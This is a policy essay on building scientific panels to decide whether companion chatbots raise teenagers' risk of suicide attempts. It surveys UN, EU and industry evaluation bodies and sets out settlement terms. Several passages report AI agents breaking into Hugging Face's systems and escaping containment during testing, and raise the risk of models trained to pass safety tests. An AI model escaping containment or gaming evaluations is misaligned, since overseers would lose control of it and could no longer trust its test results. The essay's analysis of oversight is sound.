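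The argument about driverless car safety is mainly about which human drivers to compare the cars with. Suppose a driverless fleet has one injury crash per million miles on city streets. If human drivers have four per million miles on the same streets but two across all roads, the fleet looks 75% safer on the first comparison and 50% safer on the second. The result also depends on the weather, the age of the human drivers' cars and how many minor crashes people never report. Better data and a fair choice of roads can narrow these disagreements. With chatbots, researchers still have to establish who was exposed, who came to harm and whether the harm would have happened anyway.

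## What can the scientific bodies that already exist for AI decide?

The United Nations and the European Union have each appointed a scientific panel on AI, the UK government pays for an international report, and independent evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments and companies set up these bodies to inform policy or to check for dangerous models, not to settle disputes between a company and people who say its product injured them.

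### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members must disclose their interests, and the UN has no right to review or approve their findings, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund give the panel money or in-kind support. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel also has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses.

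The panel reviews existing research and cannot demand data. Its mandate also bars it from prescribing policy, so governments can ignore its findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The summary links sycophantic AI to "several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths". The chapter on individual users is more careful about causes. Citing a news story, it says court cases "allege" that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal thoughts led to deaths. It also mentions studies in which 9% of interactions contained harmful responses, and others in which chatbots relieved loneliness in the short term about as well as people did. The panel lists gaps in the evidence, including that existing studies are snapshots that do not capture effects building up over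 time.

A death can be well documented even if its cause is poorly documented, and "linked to" could mean anything from a coincidence in timing to a proven effect. Neither passage gives a relative risk, a probability or a grade of evidence like the National Academies' categories for Agent Orange. A family's lawyers could quote the summary, and OpenAI's could quote the list of gaps. The members endorsed the report only as a broad consensus, so a reader cannot tell how many agree with any one sentence.

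The panel may also publish short briefs on subjects it chooses. The first, in September 2026, examined a single incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

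Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to this emphasis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel, in its brief, treats corporate misconduct as a technical puzzle and prefers technical fixes to legal liability. They quote the panel's warning that liability for advanced AI "raises difficult questions about causation". Their complaint is somewhat overstated, because the panel did identify the security failures and traced the agents' behaviour to the company's choices. But it resembles Casper's objection to the science court. A panel that chooses which incidents to study and how to frame them will face accusations of bias even if all its facts are correct.

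The panel has listed child safety as a possible subject for a future brief. Its next annual report is due before a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's announcement of its *Preliminary Report*.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed to create the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, funds it and provides its secretariat. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers, but Bengio and the other writers control the content. Like the UN panel, they review published research, do not recommend policies and cannot require anyone to give them data. Their conclusions have no legal consequences.

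The second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues published in February 2026, reports that a small share of companion app users show increased loneliness and less social contact. This finding leaves open whether the apps are responsible.

The two reports are not independent of each other. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. It also borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for firm evidence may find it is too late to act. Agreement between the two reports about chatbots therefore adds much less evidence than a second set of studies would.

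### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's scientific panel can have more effect because it advises a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission funds the panel and appointed its members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 and reserved at least four-fifths of the places for nationals of EU states and a few associated countries. Members serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for AI providers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

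The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Article 90 of the AI Act allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the law's test for "systemic risk", which places extra duties on the model's provider.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to approve an alert, or at least 31 votes on a panel of 60. For most of the panel's tasks, the Commission decides which members do the work, but Article 7 lets members start preparing an alert at any time.

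"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than "more likely than not". For example, a few dozen case reports of a chatbot reinforcing delusions would not establish general causation, but they might well justify suspicion. A low standard makes sense because an alert is only an invitation to investigate, which the Commission may decline. If it does investigate, it may demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, but the Commission may refuse.

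The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's work up to late November 2026, mentions no qualified alert. Panel members had instead contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed.

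Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. That should matter less for chatbots already on sale in the EU. Another weakness, which could also affect chatbots, is raised in an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

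The panel has begun planning work on harmful manipulation. Uuk also reports that a separate advisory forum has discussed AI companions as a possible subject, so chatbots may get more attention.

An alert could influence a European lawsuit, though it would not decide one. New EU product liability rules cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, courts must consider recalls and other safety interventions by authorities when they decide whether a product was defective. If an alert led the Commission to order a chatbot's withdrawal, injured users could cite that order. They would still have to show that the chatbot caused their injury, although a court can presume this if it is likely but excessively difficult to prove.

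### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*

Anthropic gave this access in October to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and relies on donations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared these staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

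In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in Goodfire, a private company.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a METR report of 5 November 2026, shows how much redaction can matter. METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. It put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help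 other developers speed up too.

Anthropic's reason may well be genuine, but other scientists still cannot check the estimate properly and must decide how much to trust METR. A redaction right would be harder to accept in a dispute over injuries, because a company could call chat logs confidential and the public might then see an evaluator's conclusion without the conversations that supported it.

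METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's work may not have been the reason, since the company said it had relied on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

None of these evaluators can force a company to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that they can inspect and warn but cannot stop a release. Their access depends on agreements with the companies, whereas a court order requires Meta to cooperate with its auditor. METR's report was about the pace of research, and an evaluator would need a different remit to find out what happened to users.

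### A panel for disputed flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a panel with a narrower job in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Security researchers usually report a software bug to the manufacturer and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. This works less well for AI models, because a developer can reply that the behaviour is not a flaw. Cattell and colleagues wanted developers to publish fuller descriptions of what their models are meant to do. If a developer then disputed a reported failure, an independent panel would rule on it.

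Such a panel could work quickly because its members could repeat the test themselves. It might establish that a chatbot often gives dangerous answers to people who say they are suicidal. That would be useful evidence in court, though the panel could not establish that those answers had led to any deaths.

Even deciding what counts as a flaw can be hard. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) observe in *Building Trust* that a security hole is already present in the software, while judgements about harmful output vary between groups and change over time. Independence is difficult too. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an openly available model. A panel of representatives from OLMo's own safety programme judged their reports.

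### Approval as a defence in court

Some US bills would give an outside check much more legal weight. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models. The original version would have let a developer use the certificate as a defence if a certified model injured someone. The bill stalled in the state senate that year.

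Supporters of this approach think the legal protection would persuade developers to accept stricter checks than the law now requires. Critics say it would shield developers from claims by the people they injure. The critics have the better argument if a certificate can defeat a claim. Developers that can choose their verifier have a reason to pick a lenient one, which gives verifiers that depend on their fees a reason to be lenient. The verifier would also assess the developer's precautions before anyone was hurt, so a claim could fail without anyone determining whether the product had caused the injury.

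A bill like SB 813 would also be one-sided. Plaintiffs would have a weaker case when a verifier approved a model, but a developer that failed to get approval would keep all its existing defences. The C8 settlement, by contrast, put both sides' legal rights at risk. A fairer bill would let the jury treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care and let the plaintiff challenge it.

### What no existing body can do

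Suppose a family and a chatbot company want to know whether a particular model raises the risk of suicide.

| Body | What it could do | Data it could demand | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Review published studies | None | Experts could cite its report |
| International AI Safety Report | Review published studies | None | Experts could cite it |
| EU scientific panel | Send an alert if it suspected a risk | Whatever the Commission agreed to request | Indirect, if the Commission acted |
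| Evaluators inside companies | Test the model, and study its users if the company agreed | Only what their agreement covers | Experts could cite whatever they were free to publish |

None of these bodies has the job of answering the family's question under a stated standard of proof. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report do not carry out studies, so they can only point out where research is missing. The EU panel works with a regulator that can compel companies to hand over information, but the regulator's task is to reduce risks, not to decide who was right about past injuries.

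None of the existing bodies has the authority to link chat logs to death and hospital records, which a study of suicide would need. Companies also don't have to accept these bodies' findings in court, the way DuPont's contract required it to.

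## How would a panel on chatbot harm have to be built?

Suppose a chatbot company, a group of families and several states want scientists to decide whether heavy use of companion chatbots raises the risk of suicide attempts among people under 18. The terms below are a hypothetical example, and the parties could choose different numbers.

| Clause | Term | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does heavy use raise or lower the risk of a suicide attempt that leads to hospital treatment or death? | C8's separate question for each disease |
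| Population | US users aged 13 to 17, with a separate answer for those who had psychiatric care before they began | C8's defined class |
| Findings | "Link", "no material link" or "too little evidence" | National Academies' Agent Orange categories |
| Standard | More likely than not; the panel also publishes its estimated probability | C8's "probable link" |
| Selection | Five scientists whom both sides accept | C8's joint choice of members |
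| Money | $50 million in escrow before work starts; none returns to the company | Late payments in the mobile phone programme |
| Data | Chat logs linked to hospital and death records; stored copies of old models | The court order that made DuPont share workers' data |
| Publication | Every study, with no veto for either side | Health Effects Institute |
| Legal effect | A link stops the company from contesting general causation; "no material link" blocks claims; "too little evidence" binds nobody | C8, with a third finding added |
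| Revision | Findings lapse after five years, or sooner if new evidence changes the answer | Judge Chhabria's objection to the 2020 Roundup plan |

The agreement should define a companion chatbot by what people discuss with it, not by its brand. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) points out that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI all offer companionship alongside other uses. Heavy use could mean averaging at least an hour a day on personal or emotional subjects over four weeks. A teenager who spends every evening doing algebra with a chatbot would not count as a heavy user.

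Suicide attempts are a better outcome to study than deaths alone because they are much more common. Suppose that 1 in 200 teenagers a year makes an attempt that leads to hospital treatment or death, and that 10% of teenagers are heavy chatbot users. A study that followed about 106,000 teenagers for a year would have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in risk among heavy users.

The panel would find a link if it thought one more likely than not. Otherwise, it would find "no material link" if the studies ruled out an increase of more than 20%, and "too little evidence" if they did not. On the same assumptions, ruling out a 20% increase would take about 525,000 teenagers, five times as many as detecting a 50% increase. Only a very large study could clear the company's product, so the company would have a reason to hand over its records.

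The panel would answer separately for teenagers with earlier psychiatric care because an overall average could hide harm to them. If heavy use doubled the risk only in a group that accounts for a tenth of attempts, attempts would rise by just 10% overall, and the panel might clear the product for everyone.

If the two sides could not agree on members, the 2020 Roundup plan would have let an outside organisation choose them. If they could not agree on an organisation either, each side would have picked two members, and those four would have picked the fifth, according to Lieff and colleagues. This method would always produce a panel, but four of its five members would be chosen by one side or the other. Naming the outside organisation in the agreement would be safer.

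Monsanto would have paid for the Roundup plan in stages over several years. Staged payments are risky with a young company. Character.AI now has a Chapter 11 case, the US bankruptcy procedure for reorganising a company, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). The $50 million is more than the C8 panel's 12 studies cost, and with the chat logs, the panel would not need a survey as expensive as C8's.

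If the company deleted logs or old models after signing, the rules would bar the panel from concluding that there was "no material link" for the period those logs or models covered. Otherwise, the company could benefit from deleting them.

Either side could ask for an early review, and scientists outside the panel would decide whether a new study was likely to change the answer. Finished cases would stay closed, but a changed finding would apply to all other claims, including those blocked by an earlier finding of "no material link". The time limits for suing would be paused in the meantime.

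### Findings that outlive a model

A finding about one named model loses much of its value once the company replaces that model. Lawsuits already target chatbot design more broadly. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The panel could therefore study features that many models share, such as long memory, flattery and romantic role play.

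Each feature would need a test that an outside laboratory could repeat:

- **Long memory:** how often the chatbot brings up personal details that a test user mentioned more than 30 days earlier.
- **Flattery:** how often it endorses a false or self-destructive belief.
- **Romantic role play:** how often it continues a romantic scene after the test user says they are 15.

The laboratory would score every version that teenagers had used, and researchers would compare attempt rates between users of high-scoring and low-scoring versions. The panel might conclude, for example, that heavy use raises the risk when a chatbot endorses such beliefs in more than 20% of test conversations. The laboratory would then test each new model, and the finding would apply to any that scored above 20%. A company could avoid the finding by making its chatbot less flattering, which would also protect users.

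The effects of features that change together are hard to separate. ChatGPT's flattering update and its longer memory both arrived around April 2025, for example, so dates alone cannot show which mattered. A company could instead randomly assign users to the existing product, a version without long memory, a version with less flattery, or a version with both changes. Comparing the four groups would show the effect of each feature and whether the combination is worse than either alone.

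The panel should also choose only a few features to test, and choose them before it sees any results. Even three independent tests of harmless features would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

Companies might train their models to pass the tests. The laboratory should therefore keep the test conversations secret, replace them regularly and compare the scores with samples of real chats. Even without such training, a score could become misleading if a later model combined an old feature with a new one, such as realistic video. This is another reason for findings to lapse after five years.

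### What each side would gain and give up

The parties could create the panel through a settlement, or a legislature could create it by statute. A settlement would cover one company, the people who sued it, and any class a court approved, while a statute could cover the whole industry.

| Version | Party | Gains | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Company | A pause in trials, and a chance to end claims over attempts | $50 million, its logs, and its defence on general causation if there is a link |
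| Settlement | Families | Interim payments, and research they could not afford | Up to four years, and their claims over attempts if there is no material link |
| Settlement | States | Immediate safeguards, and evidence for future rules | Claims that the product caused attempts, if there is no material link |
| Statute | Companies | Shared costs, equal treatment of rivals, and a presumption in their favour if there is no material link | A levy, compulsory access to data, and the burden of disproving a link |
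| Statute | Families | Coverage without joining a class, and no outright bar on claims | Certainty, because a company could still rebut a link |
| Statute | Government | Evidence for regulation | The power to replace members or rewrite findings |

The best time for a settlement is probably before the first verdicts, because once juries start to favour one side, that side will have less reason to accept a panel. By late October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen, so neither side has a winning record to protect. The same was true when DuPont and its neighbours reached their agreement. The pressure to settle is growing. The twelve coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco had become 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

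Families should keep the right to seek punitive damages, since the judge objected when Bayer's plans took it away. The settlement also needs a rule for children, because their parents would decide whether they stayed in the class. Teenagers could have the right to leave once they turn 18, but only until the panel announces a provisional finding, because after that people would tend to leave only if they expected to lose.

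OpenAI has said it wants policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company", as Newsroom America reported. A statute would suit that aim better than a settlement. A statute could also authorise researchers to link teenagers' chats to hospital records, whereas under a settlement they would need consent from families or a waiver from an ethics board.

Congress may be reluctant to create a new body. According to The Fulcrum, the White House's March 2026 framework for AI law opposes a new federal AI agency and open-ended liability, but would let states enforce their own child-protection laws. Congress could instead give the work to an existing institution such as the National Academies, or several states could pass matching laws and pool their data. A small state alone would have too few teenagers to rule out a 20% increase.

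Under a statute, a panel's finding of a link would create a presumption that the company could rebut, which is safer constitutionally than making the finding conclusive. Companies would probably ask for something in return. Goldberg and Hansen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, argue that only people who have been injured should be able to bring private lawsuits over AI, because lawyers who can collect penalties for technical violations will sue even when nobody was hurt. A legislature could offer that limit in exchange for the presumption, with little effect on families whose children had attempted suicide.

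### A four-year timetable

The Roundup plan gave its panel four years, which the court could extend. If the companies have kept their chat logs, a chatbot panel might finish in the same time despite doing its own research, because researchers could use those logs and past hospital records instead of waiting for new cases.

1. **Months 0 to 6:** The company pays the money into escrow, preserves its logs and introduces basic safeguards. The parties choose the members, who publish their study plans.
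2. **Month 12:** The panel reports on existing research and on tests with invented users.
3. **Month 24:** It publishes the first results from linked records.
4. **Month 36:** It announces a provisional finding. Both sides respond, and a second group of scientists checks the methods.
5. **Month 42:** It announces its final finding.
6. **Month 48:** Trials resume, even if the panel has not finished.

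The interim reports should contain results but no verdict on whether there is a link. The C8 Science Panel says it shared each study with the court, residents and other scientists when the study was ready, and judged the links in a separate stage. If a chatbot panel did the same, regulators and parents could act on an alarming result at month 24, while the legal consequences would wait for the full evidence.

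### Objections to the design

Pausing trials rewards a company for delay. Lieff and colleagues conceded that the pause in the Roundup plan was "a significant benefit for Monsanto", but they thought it would harm users little because the courts were already slow. The only federal Roundup injury case that had gone to trial was still under appeal more than four years after the plaintiff filed it, and no plaintiff had yet collected on a judgment. That argument is reasonable, but teenagers would still be using the chatbots during a pause.

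The agreement should therefore pause only the trials. Lawyers could continue to collect documents and question witnesses, and the states could pursue their claims that OpenAI deceived the public. Families in need should receive interim payments. Such payments would have taken 77% of the Roundup fund after expenses. The company should pay more for every month of delay it causes.

An early finding of "no link" could bar valid claims. Under the Roundup plan, users would have lost if the panel concluded that "no causal link has been shown", so weak evidence would have counted against them. A third finding and a right to reopen the question remove much of this danger. Some families could still lose a valid claim because a court would not revive a case it had already closed, but a company would have little reason to sign an agreement that gave it no finality.

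Defendants may prefer to leave the question open, because a company can then settle cases one at a time and avoid paying for research that might count against it. Better terms will not persuade a company that expects those settlements to be cheap, but firm trial dates might.

A court could also order the company to pay for research, which the law professor Alexandra Lahav calls a "knowledge remedy". The trial judge in the C8 case tried this. An appeal court reversed the order, but the settlement then provided for the research, as Lieff and colleagues recount. Judges may not have the power to order this, so if a company refuses to settle, a statute is more dependable.

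Experts also have no special authority on questions of value. Treating an increase of up to 20% as immaterial, as this design does, is a value judgement, so the parties or the legislature should set that figure after hearing from parents, teenagers and doctors. The panel should then report the risk and any benefits it finds, without recommending whether teenagers should be allowed to use the product.

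Finally, the founding agreement should say that the panel's work is no reason to postpone regulation. Tech Policy Press warns that conclusive evidence of harm from AI may come too slowly for regulation to limit present dangers. Brookings argues for treating companion chatbots as a public health threat and banning them for minors, as the proposed federal GUARD Act would do.

Under the cost rule, a ban would still need stronger evidence than a reminder to take a break, because it would also affect teenagers who benefit from chatbots. Brookings cites a report in which 18% of teenagers used chatbots for advice on personal issues and 15% for companionship. Research could continue under a ban, because the panel could study records from before it and compare states that introduced it at different times.

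### A compensation fund instead

A no-fault compensation fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Several proposals would adapt the US vaccine scheme to AI. Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025) proposes a state-backed fund for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision with temporary exemptions from some laws. Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* proposes one for patients injured by medical AI, who may be unable to show that a doctor or company breached a duty.

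Another Brookings article proposes a fund for victims of self-driving cars, partly because uncertainty over liability could deter manufacturers and insurers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks at vaccine, nuclear and environmental schemes as models for dealing with AI harms that cross national borders. It argues that national liability laws handle such harms badly.

A fund removes the need to prove fault, but somebody still has to decide whether the product caused the injury. This is usually easy when a self-driving car hits a cyclist, but much harder after a suicide attempt. The US scheme for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and other pandemic products requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" and gives people one year to claim, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. A chatbot fund with the same standard of evidence would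 pay almost nobody today.

A more generous fund could pay every heavy user who attempted suicide. If heavy use raised the risk by 50%, about two-thirds of the payments would go to people who would have attempted suicide anyway. Legislators might accept that if the payments were modest, but they would first need a reason to think the risk was real, so a fund would work better after a panel had reported. Companies whose models scored high on harmful features could pay a larger levy, since a flat one would give them no reason to make their products safer.

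### An accident investigation board instead

An accident board investigates one event and tries to prevent the next. Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, which trains people in policymaking, has drafted such a process for Utah's AI office, modelled on those in aviation and health care. Officials, developers and industry experts would look for root causes instead of someone to punish, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* Companies in Utah's sandbox would pledge to publish the findings.

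*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Some organisations would have to report incidents, while others and members of the public could do so voluntarily. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, also wants mandatory reporting with the power to investigate, because he considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient. In November 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). The bill followed a series of technology outages, so its sponsors may not have had suicides in mind.

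A board could begin within days of a teenager's death, secure the chat logs and work out why a safeguard failed. It might find, for example, that the chatbot stopped suggesting a crisis line late in a long conversation. But it could not establish whether the teenager would have lived if the safeguard had worked, and even a hundred such investigations would have the same weakness as case reports.

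US law keeps the aviation board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for an AI panel would encourage companies to cooperate, but families would have to prove their cases without the panel's conclusions.

An accident board is probably the easiest of these bodies to create, because nobody has to give up a legal claim or defence. Its investigations could also help a panel choose which features to study. A board may be enough for a family that wants to know why a chatbot answered their child as it did. But to prove in court that heavy use can cause suicide attempts, the family would need the kind of evidence a panel could produce.
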